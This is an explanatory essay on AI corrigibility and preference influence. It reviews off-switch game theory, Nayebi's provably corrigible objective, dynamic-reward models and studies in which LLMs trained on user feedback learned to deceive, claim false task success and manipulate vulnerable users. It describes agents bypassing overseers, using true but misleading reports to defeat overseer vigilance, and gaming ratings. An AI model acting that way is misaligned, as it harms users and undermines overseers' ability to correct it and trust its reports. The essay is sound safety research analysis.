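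Obedience doesn't depend on values, but it requires a definition of shutdown. Abruptly switching off an agent that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and may achieve little if the agent has passed its work to other agents. Ideally, the agent would stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly. Including the handover in the definition of shutdown also makes caution easier to satisfy, because people can then stop the agent without losing electricity.

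Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, writes that researchers still need a theory of how to assure vigilance, especially how to give an agent an incentive to tell its overseer everything she needs to know. Causal diagrams can show whether the agent has an incentive to influence her request to stop, but not how strong the influence is, and Carey notes that obedience, vigilance and caution depend on exactly how one variable responds to another. To measure that response for a chatbot, a developer would need data on when users ask to stop with and without its influence, and a separate way of judging when they should have asked.

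## A five-part objective with a proof of corrigibility

Carey and Everitt's algorithm for shutdown instructability needs the user's true values as input. An older idea is to leave the agent unsure of those values, so that it treats a request to stop as information about them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this uncertainty gives an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead ranks waiting for approval above all the agent's other goals, and doesn't rely on the agent's uncertainty.

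### An agent that asks because it is unsure

In the off-switch game, an agent considers one action, whose value to the human is U. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the agent off. The agent's objective is to maximise U, but it doesn't know U's value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the server agent is considering a clean-up command. It believes that there is an 80% chance that the command is worth 4 points to the overseer and a 20% chance that it costs her 6. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average. If she knows which case it is and decides accordingly, waiting is worth 3.2 points, because she stops the harmful commands. The agent's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and its best alternative:

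$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\},$$

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action of value U. Here Δ is 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is perfectly rational, and is positive if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The incentive exists only because her decision depends on U. If she stopped a random 20% of commands, waiting would be worth 1.6 points and the agent would do better to act. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², the two effects separate:

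$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

C is the event that she overrules the agent's best guess, so the second term is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random. The first term is larger when the agent is less certain and when her approval depends more strongly on how good the action is.

### When the overseer errs or the agent is overconfident

The next table shows how the comparison changes if the overseer makes the wrong decision in some share of cases, and if the agent has a different belief about the command.

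| Agent's belief that the command helps | Overseer's error rate | Act at once | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2.00 | 3.20 |
| 80% | 5% | 2.00 | 2.98 |
| 80% | 30% | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 98% | 0% | 3.80 | 3.92 |
| 98% | 5% | 3.80 | 3.72 |

With a belief of 80%, the agent defers to the human unless she errs more than about 27% of the time. With a belief of 98%, it bypasses her even if she errs only 3% of the time. An agent that is completely certain defers only to a human who never errs. If the true chance is 80% and the human errs 5% of the time, the agent with a belief of 98% bypasses her and expects to get her 3.8 points on average. It actually gets her 2, and deferring would have gotten her 2.98.

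An agent is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. A developer can't fix overconfidence by making the agent as unsure as possible, because the agent would then be bad at choosing which action to propose. In their simulations, the resulting loss grew with the number of actions the agent could choose from. They also note that the off switch is the agent's only source of information in the game. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

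Clark argues that an agent with a settled goal gains by managing the people who can stop it. Clark accepts that an agent uncertain about its goal would defer to humans, but only if its uncertainty is well calibrated and the human is rational. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi added that such an agent has an incentive to manipulate its evidence, for example by drugging people so that they report being satisfied.

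### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even a perfectly rational human may not get an agent to defer if the agent knows things that she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following value:

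| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best rule is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which earns the pair 1 point on average. They earn 1.75 points if the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, although this bypasses a rational user who shares the assistant's goal. If the assistant could tell her the type of code, it could always wait, and they would earn 2 points.

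Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a second variant of the example, the human has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always wait, which averages 1. If she sees the whole number, always waiting averages 7/6, but a better plan is for the assistant to run type A code at once and wait only with type B. She can then infer from the wait that the code is type B, so she can approve it on version 1.1 and refuse it on 1.0. This raises the average to 4/3, but a user with version 1.1 now sometimes gets type A code that she had no chance to refuse.

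Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer if it can tell the human everything it has observed. But a partial improvement in communication can backfire. In one construction, letting the assistant send one more message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. If the human ignores what the assistant's decision to defer reveals, giving her more information can also lower the payoff, so the assistant could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

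### Five components in order of priority

Nayebi starts from the partially observable game and adds messages from the agent to the human. The agent's objective is a weighted sum of five components, $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$. The weights in the table are an invented example.

| Component | What it measures | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U_1$ | Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off | 34 |
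| $U_2$ | Access to the switch | 0 if the expected chance that the switch works stays the same, down to −1 | 23 |
| $U_3$ | Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| $U_4$ | Low impact | 0 if a set of auxiliary measures stays the same, down to −1 | 21 |
| $U_5$ | The task | between −B and B (here B = 1) | 1 |

The auxiliary measures for $U_4$ can be anything the designer wants the agent to leave alone, such as the power supply. Besides being in descending order, the weights have to satisfy three conditions, which Nayebi calls weight gaps:

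$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5,$$

where |c| is the size of the smallest impact penalty other than zero (0.1 in the example).

The proof takes a policy that breaks a rule, replaces the offending choice with a permitted one, and shows that the total rises. Waiting scores lowest when the agent also lies, has the greatest possible impact and does as badly as possible at its task. With the example weights, that total is 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10 points. The highest total for acting unasked is −34 + 22 + 1 = −11, so the agent always waits. Given that it waits, telling the truth scores at least 34 points and lying at most 13, so it tells the truth. Avoiding even the smallest impact penalty is worth 2.1 points, more than the 2 points it could gain on its task, so the task affects its choices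 only after waiting, truthfulness and impact are settled.

By the single-step theorem, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, makes only true statements and has no measured impact, and within those limits it does its task as well as possible. The first three properties hold whatever the human and the agent know and however the human replies. In the file-deletion game, Nayebi's agent therefore always waits. If the user ignores its messages, she and the agent earn 1 point instead of 1.75. If it tells her the type of code and she uses that information, they earn 2.

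Nayebi motivates the separate components with another theorem, about agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. If such an agent can overwrite its rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any genuine one, it will do so. So no single reward function can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment that offers this option. But the weighted sum of the five components is also a single reward, and the gaps between the weights don't help once the agent has replaced the sum with a constant. The theorems about the five components exclude this case by assuming that rewards stay within the range set by the weights. The February 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds an auxiliary measure that penalises any change to the agent's own values.

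*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem with a list of utilities that the agent compares in order instead of adding up. No gain on a lower utility can outweigh a loss on a higher one, so the designer doesn't have to calculate how far apart to set their weights.

### What the theorem assumes about the overseer

If an agent always asks for approval before acting, its usefulness depends on its overseer's decisions. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who approves everything. If acting is worth −2 to her and shutting down is worth −1, she gets −2 even when the agent waits for her approval, tells the truth and obeys.

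The theorem on net benefit therefore adds two assumptions, that the overseer is vigilant and that shutdown does no harm on average. The agent's truthfulness and obedience then make it shutdown instructable, and Carey and Everitt's proof gives an expected utility of at least 0. However, Carey and Everitt's definition requires the agent to ensure that the overseer is vigilant, whereas this theorem assumes it. Nayebi calls the assumption mild, but it is probably the hardest condition to check when the agent writes everything the overseer reads about its plans.

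The theorem also measures benefit by $U_5$, the task utility in the agent's own objective. If $U_5$ is a score that a model learned from users' ratings, as Nayebi suggests for language models, the theorem shows that the expected score is at least 0. The overseer benefits only to the extent that the score reflects what is good for her.

### True statements that mislead

True messages are not enough to preserve vigilance, which makes it a less reasonable assumption. Suppose the server agent proposes moving a database. In 60% of cases, the overseer gains 5 points from the move. In the rest, the move slows her website down until someone reverses it, and she loses 10 points. The agent can tell which case it is from the two tests that failed, but in either case it can truthfully write that 98 of 100 tests passed.

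If it explains the two failures, she approves only the good moves and gains an average of 3 points per proposal. If it mentions only the 98 successes and she takes this at face value, she approves every move and loses 1 point on average. An agent whose task score counts completed moves prefers the second message. $U_3$ gives both messages the same score, since every sentence in both is true.

A perfectly rational overseer who knew the agent's policy would notice that the agent sends the same message in good and bad cases. She would be vigilant, but only by refusing every move, including the good ones, so she would get 0 instead of 3.

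Nayebi acknowledges in the proof that a true message can omit crucial information, and relies on the impact penalty to deal with the consequences. Among the true messages that remain after the first four components are applied, the agent chooses the one that leads to the highest task utility, given how the human actually responds. The objective therefore rewards selective emphasis unless only one message has the lowest impact, which leaves the agent no choice.

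The 2026 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* says that $U_4$ blocks true statements that mislead people "toward irreversible outcomes". $U_4$ covers only effects that the auxiliary measures register. The slow website is reversible, so it may not count. $U_4$ could even encourage a different kind of selective emphasis, because the penalty depends on what happens after the overseer replies. If an urgent repair has a large measured impact and refusing it has none, the agent scores higher by making true statements that lead her to refuse. To preserve vigilance, a designer would also have to require the agent to disclose whatever would change her decision, and the agent would need to know what that is.

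### Small errors over many rounds

The exact theorem assumes a perfectly specified objective and an agent that maximises it perfectly. Nayebi also bounds the effect of errors. In one round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has a measured impact is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

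The Δs are the margins by which the permitted choices outscore the others, which are 1, 21 and 0.1 with the example weights. $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error in the learned objective. To keep the failure probability below 1%, the total error would have to be below about 0.0009 points, on a scale that runs from −101 to 57. Wider gaps between the weights would allow larger errors.

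The paper's abstract gives the learned components' error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error in any possible history. A component can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few unusual situations, and an agent that maximises the learned objective has a reason to seek out the situations where that objective is too high.

Over T rounds, the agent maximises a discounted sum, in which a reward counts γ times as much for each round of delay. New agents that it creates inherit its objective. The bound on the probability of any failure now includes the factor

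$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}.$$

This factor grows quickly when γ is small. A violation in a late round barely changes the discounted total, so a nearly optimal agent can still commit one.

Yet the theorem needs a small γ. Each margin must be larger than $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. Otherwise, later rewards could make breaking a rule now worthwhile. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 in the best case. This limit seems too high, because the third margin is smaller than $\alpha_4$, while $B_{\max}$ is more than four times $\alpha_4$, since the first three weights are each larger than $\alpha_4$. The condition therefore requires $\alpha_4 > 8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which holds only if γ is below 1/9. The factor is then at least 7,381 for five rounds and about 436 million for ten.

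For larger γ, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards, meaning that any reward outside a fixed range counts as the nearest value within it. If clipping made a γ of 0.99 possible, the factor for 100 rounds would be only about 171. But Nayebi doesn't work out how to clip the rewards without removing the differences between components that the weight gaps are meant to protect.

### A meter for loss of control

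An overseer may also lose control gradually, without any single violation. Nayebi represents this with a control meter $M_t$ between 0 (full control) and 1 (none). Each action raises the meter by an amount that the designer assigns to its risk, plus random noise that averages zero. If there are no failures, the bound is

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{t<T} M_t > \lambda\Big) \le e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}.$$

For 100 rounds and λ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 0.996, so the theorem allows a 99.6% chance that the overseer loses at least nine tenths of her control. Even for a single round and λ = 1, the bound is 61%.

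The bound is so weak because the proof allows the meter to cross its whole range in one step. If no step could move the meter by more than 0.05, the same inequality would give about 20% for 100 rounds. To use that figure, a designer would have to show that no single message or action can reduce the overseer's control by more than 5 percentage points.

The proof also assumes that the agent's moves never raise the meter's expected value. Since the meter starts at 0 and can't go below it, this assumption alone implies that it never leaves 0, and the formula adds nothing. The assumption is hard to justify because it comes from the definition of multi-step corrigibility, and none of the five components measures the meter. An agent could wait, tell the truth, have no measured impact and get approval for an action whose assigned risk is positive, and the meter would rise. The 2026 version of *Core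 Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes the meter as a mathematical device used only to prove the bound, so the bound is not evidence that a real overseer keeps control.

### A condition on net benefit that leaves no room for error

The multi-step theorem also guarantees that the human does at least as well as she would with immediate shutdown if the errors are small enough. Nayebi notes that the limit on errors is meaningful only if g ≥ B, where g is the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure and B is the largest value the task utility can take in a round.

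An average can't exceed the maximum, so g is at most B, and the condition holds only if g equals B. In that case, every round without a failure has the best possible result, and the permitted error, which is proportional to g − B, is zero. The theorem therefore guarantees a benefit only for an agent that performs perfectly and makes no errors.

The paper's wording suggests another reading, in which g is the total utility over all rounds. A total can easily exceed B, but then the formula fails, because the proof multiplies g by the (discounted) number of rounds. Suppose B is 1, there are ten rounds worth 0.2 each, and discounting is negligible. The total is 2, so the formula gives a net benefit of about (2 − 1) × 10 = 10 points. The human gets only 2 points in all, and shutdown is worth at least 0 on average by assumption, so her net benefit can't be more than 2. The 2026 version has the same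 condition and the same formula.

The theorem has this problem because it allows shutdown to be worth B in every round. If shutdown is always worth exactly 0, a similar argument shows that the human benefits on average as long as the probability of failure is at most g/(B + g), which is about 17% when B = 1 and g = 0.2. This repair still assumes vigilance, which by itself ensures only that g is at least 0. If g is 0, the permitted probability of failure is also 0.

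### An agent in an empty environment

The guarantees so far apply to an agent that has Nayebi's objective. If an attacker replaced that objective, a verifier would have to check an arbitrary agent. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

Like Franco and Gershenson's proof, Nayebi's uses an agent that commits a violation only if some arbitrary program finishes. Nayebi puts this agent in a dummy environment that doesn't affect the argument.

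The result would therefore be the same if no agent could influence anyone. It does not show whether people are harder to model than machines, or whether persuasion makes verification harder.

### Testing for a limited time

Verification is easier if it covers only the first H steps. Nayebi claims that an efficient randomised test can then decide whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. The verifier runs the agent and its environment many times, adds noise to each result to protect private data, and declares the agent safe if the estimated rate of violations is below one quarter. The test reveals only whether the agent passed, so a company wouldn't have to disclose its model or its users' data.

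This procedure can't distinguish a small probability of violation from zero. With enough runs, it reliably passes an agent that violates corrigibility 10% of the time. A lower threshold would help, but no number of runs can establish that the probability is exactly zero. Without the added noise, about 3,000 runs with no violations show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, and about 3 million show that it is below one in a million.

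A cleverer method is unlikely to achieve what the theorem claims. An agent could, for example, set 100 switches at random and misbehave exactly when the settings solve a certain logic puzzle. Its probability of misbehaving is zero if the puzzle has no solution, and could be as low as one in 2¹⁰⁰ if it has one. An efficient test for whether that probability is zero would also be an efficient way to tell whether any such puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows one. Sampling supports the weaker claim that violations within H steps are rarer than a stated rate.

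Even that claim covers only the simulated environment. The verifier needs the environment as a program, and for a corrigible agent that program has to simulate how the overseer reads messages and decides what to approve. If the simulated overseer reads every test report in full and the real one reads only the first line, the result doesn't apply to the real one. Nayebi considers horizons of thousands of tokens, the length used in current adversarial testing (a token is a word or part of one). A test of that length can't show how an overseer's decisions change after she has read the agent's reports for several months.

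## Assistants trained on ratings from users they influence

A lender's model could change how its borrowers behaved, but the definition of a default stayed the same. An assistant that learns from its users' ratings has no such fixed standard, because what it has already shown users may change what they want, and so what they rate highly.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have caused this change of mind, because soothing her worries satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. By the end, Alice is truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

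### When the reward function can change

A Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, has a single reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues' dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has a family of them:

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle, \qquad T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. Here θ describes the person rather than a lender's model, and includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what the agent does. T gives the probability of the next state and the next θ, so an action can change both the world and how she evaluates what the agent does.

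An engineer could treat θ as part of the state. This would describe how the person changes, but not which version of her should score the agent. Carroll and colleagues call a process "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function she could come to have. In that case, the designer has to choose how to score a whole sequence of events, and that choice determines which kinds of influence count as success.

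Suppose a news assistant decides each day whether to add an alarming story to a reader's feed. In this invented example, she initially values an ordinary feed at 2 points and a feed with an alarming story at −1. After a day with an alarming story, she craves another, so she values a feed with one at 4 points and an ordinary feed at 0. A day with an ordinary feed restores her original preferences. The table shows each two-day plan's score under her initial preferences, her preferences on each day, and her final preferences.

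| Plan | Initial preferences | Current preferences | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the feed alone on both days | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave it alone, then alarm her | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Alarm her, then leave it alone | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Alarm her on both days | −2 | 3 | 8 |

If the assistant alarms her on both days, she dislikes the first story and likes the second, so the total under her current preferences is −1 + 4 = 3. Under her final preferences, each story scores 4, including the one she disliked when she read it. An assistant that maximises her final preferences therefore alarms her on both days, while one that maximises her initial or current preferences leaves the feed alone. Over three days, alarming her also scores higher under her current preferences, by 7 points to 6.

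Adding up current preferences assumes that a point means the same before and after the change. If points counted half as much once she craved alarming stories, three days of them would be worth only 3. We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad. If the assistant instead offered piano practice, which she dislikes on the first day and enjoys from then on, the numbers would be the same, but the assistant would be acting as a good teacher. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the influence in their own examples can seem desirable if the story is changed and the mathematics is kept the same.

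### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to whose preferences count. They measure influence against an "inaction policy", under which the system does nothing and the person's preferences develop without its influence. In the news example, inaction means leaving the feed alone.

| Notion | What the agent maximises | Choice in the news example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
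| Real-time reward | Each step, scored by the person's preferences at that step | Alarms her if it plans for three days or more | Permits influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | All steps, scored by her last preferences | Alarms her | Permits almost any influence |
| Initial reward | All steps, scored by her first preferences | Leaves the feed alone | Can lock in her first preferences, or make her miserable |
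| Natural shifts reward | All steps, scored by the preferences she would have had without the system | Leaves the feed alone | Can't help her improve on those preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided her preferences develop as they would without the system | Leaves the feed alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | Leaves the feed alone, unless she already craves alarm | Ignores later harm and limits what the system can do |
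| Privileged reward | All steps, scored by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Requires someone to decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | An outcome that no version of her likes less than inaction | Leaves the feed alone | Often permits only inaction |

An assistant that maximises a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it until his assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he hates it, and every further step scores −10 under his new preferences. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences still makes him a poet and keeps him one. So does an assistant that uses the preferences he would have had without its influence,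 because he would still have wanted to be a poet.

An assistant can also trap people in their initial preferences. If the news reader already craves alarming stories when the assistant first learns what she likes, it keeps supplying them. If she lost the craving for some other reason, the assistant would bring it back. Asking her again from time to time wouldn't necessarily help, since she might repeat that she wants alarming stories.

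Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, limits the agent to *unambiguously desirable* policies, which every reward function the person could come to have scores at least as high as inaction. Among these, the agent picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The other seven notions can all select policies that leave some version of the person worse off than if the system didn't exist. But ParetoUD would forbid the piano lessons, because the person's original preferences score the first lesson below an ordinary day.

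All of this assumes that the designer already knows every reward function and how each action changes it, so better information about people would not resolve the disagreement. The model also can't directly represent a person's preferences about being changed, such as the one Alice had when she told her assistant in advance to refuse her later requests.

This choice is implicit in existing training methods. Under simplifying assumptions, Carroll and colleagues treat recommenders that maximise clicks over time as optimising real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a "reward model" to predict people's ratings, then trains the assistant to score well on it. RLHF resembles final reward because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

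Developers don't always treat this as a choice. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a deployed recommender, states that feedback signals "directly reflect real user preferences". Training on those signals raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the signals reflect what users want when they watch, including anything the recommender has led them to want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on the DR-MDP and argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not inherently bad. It abandons the goal of a theoretical guarantee of neutrality and recommends governing that influence responsibly.

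### How far ahead the agent plans

A designer might hope to prevent harmful influence by limiting how far ahead the agent plans. In the news example, alarming the reader scores 3 points less than leaving her feed alone on the first day, and 2 points more on each later day. By her current preferences, alarming her gives a higher total only from the third day. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of DR-MDPs, in which one action permanently switches the person from one reward function to another. If her average reward after the switch is higher than the best she could get without it, an agent that maximises real-time reward will make the switch whenever it plans far enough ahead. Planning further ahead also makes new kinds of influence possible, such as those that take many conversations.

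But a longer horizon can also discourage influence that lowers later reward. Clickbait gets a recommender more engagement today but makes users trust it less later, so only a system that optimizes beyond today has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. With final reward, shortening the horizon to a single day doesn't remove the incentive to influence the reader in the news example, because alarming her scores 4 points by her resulting preferences, while leaving her alone scores 2.

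It is also hard to be sure that an agent is short-sighted. Krueger and colleagues built a test in which an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should never cooperate, and agents trained with an ordinary method almost never did. When the researchers added the outer loop from their prediction and news recommender tests, which replaces the worst-scoring agents with copies of the best, many agents learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent copying.

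This happened even when the loop copied agents after every step, so looking further ahead can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago, so it tends to have a higher reward and get copied. Q-learning, a standard learning method, was vulnerable to the same correlation without any outer loop. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time although its objective ignored the future.

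The researchers ran the news recommender 20 times with and without the outer loop. The loop increased the shift in users only for learners that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate learners shifted their users less than ordinary training did, so a test on a weak system could have been falsely reassuring. A formula written by the researchers always increased users' interest in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, so small environments like these can show what a training method exploits but not how readers respond to news.

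### Language models rewarded by simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models directly on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The conversations began from about 128,000 situations in four settings, and each lasted only one or two turns.

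| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
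| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds, although it had rarely shown most of them before. At first, every simulated user gave what Williams and colleagues call "gameable" feedback, meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth, so the researchers varied the share of gameable users in that setting. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The background text described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those descriptions.

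A low average failure rate can hide this kind of harm. For example, if the model gives harmful encouragement in 90% of its conversations with 2% of users, the overall rate is 1.8%. A reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 16% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and a standard test set may contain no such users. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. When 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference.

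The countermeasures worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on the public tests, which made it look safer than it was. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from claiming false successes to steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Letting the model reason before it answered did not help either. It almost never decided against the harmful advice, and usually justified it as good for the user.

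Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the effect isn't limited to one small model. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes models more harmful.

Simulated users can show what training does if some people rate answers in a certain way, but not how many people rate answers that way. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority does. The experiment also provides little evidence about changing preferences, because prompts fixed what most of the simulated users wanted, and the model learned to exploit weaknesses that were already there.

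Later studies suggest that the results depend on the details of the simulation. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) modifies these settings and concludes that safety training can increase or decrease harmful behaviour, depending on how the environment is designed. In two of the settings, all the original users were gameable, so the paper adds users who aren't. It also uses a reward that predicts a user's overall satisfaction, so a model can improve its score harmlessly, for example by writing better answers. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a study of frontier models, finds that a ranking of models by how much they manipulate in one task doesn't carry over to another. The highest rates of manipulation required prompts that explicitly permitted it, which are unusual in deployed systems. A low rate in one environment is therefore only weak evidence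 that the rate will be low in another.

A model may deteriorate even when users reward nothing harmful. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that misalignment can build up when a model keeps learning from its own harmless-looking outputs. The paper includes a setting in which simulated users praise only features that an answer really has and accept refusals without objection. If a model got worse in this setting, the cause could not be users rewarding harm.

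Evidence from real users' reactions is less dramatic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot to be helpful and safe and to earn "Love" reactions, which users had often given to affectionate goodbyes. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with a moderate weight on these reactions and to 2.8% with a high weight, at which the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. Safety and helpfulness largely held up, and lowering the weight limited the problem. The study confirms that training on real users' approval can reinforce a superficial habit, though this one was silly and easy to see.

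### Paid evaluators and a disputed result

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They scored the answers with either a reward model made for this task or a general one based on public votes between chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests.

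They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in programming. For each task, the evaluators judged answers that the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten for each program, and were paid more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
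|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' answers after training, although the answers were correct only slightly more often. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the models were trained, so the effect didn't come from a few careless people. Evaluators also spent at least as much time on the later answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

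In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the original study's code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them to fewer than 500 before giving them to the model. The critics estimate that this left 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from the text. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward a convincing argument without being able to check whether it was true. When the critics repeated the original training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

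They then repeated the question-answering experiment with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

The critics' own check doesn't support their claim that the missing text caused the entire original effect. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, whereas in the original study it fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the added reasoning may also have made a difference. They tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. For programming, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised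 if this explained most of the effect.

Wen's team stand by their claim in a reply published with the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that truncating inputs is common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long text.

The finding that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models still stands, but the critique undermines the conclusion that ordinary RLHF produces such models, at least when the model has enough information to earn its reward by being right. This also weakens the case for the simulated experiments, because Williams and colleagues cite Wen's study as evidence that the effect occurs with real people. The critics still accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and one of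 them, Carroll, also co-wrote the DR-MDP paper and the study with simulated users.

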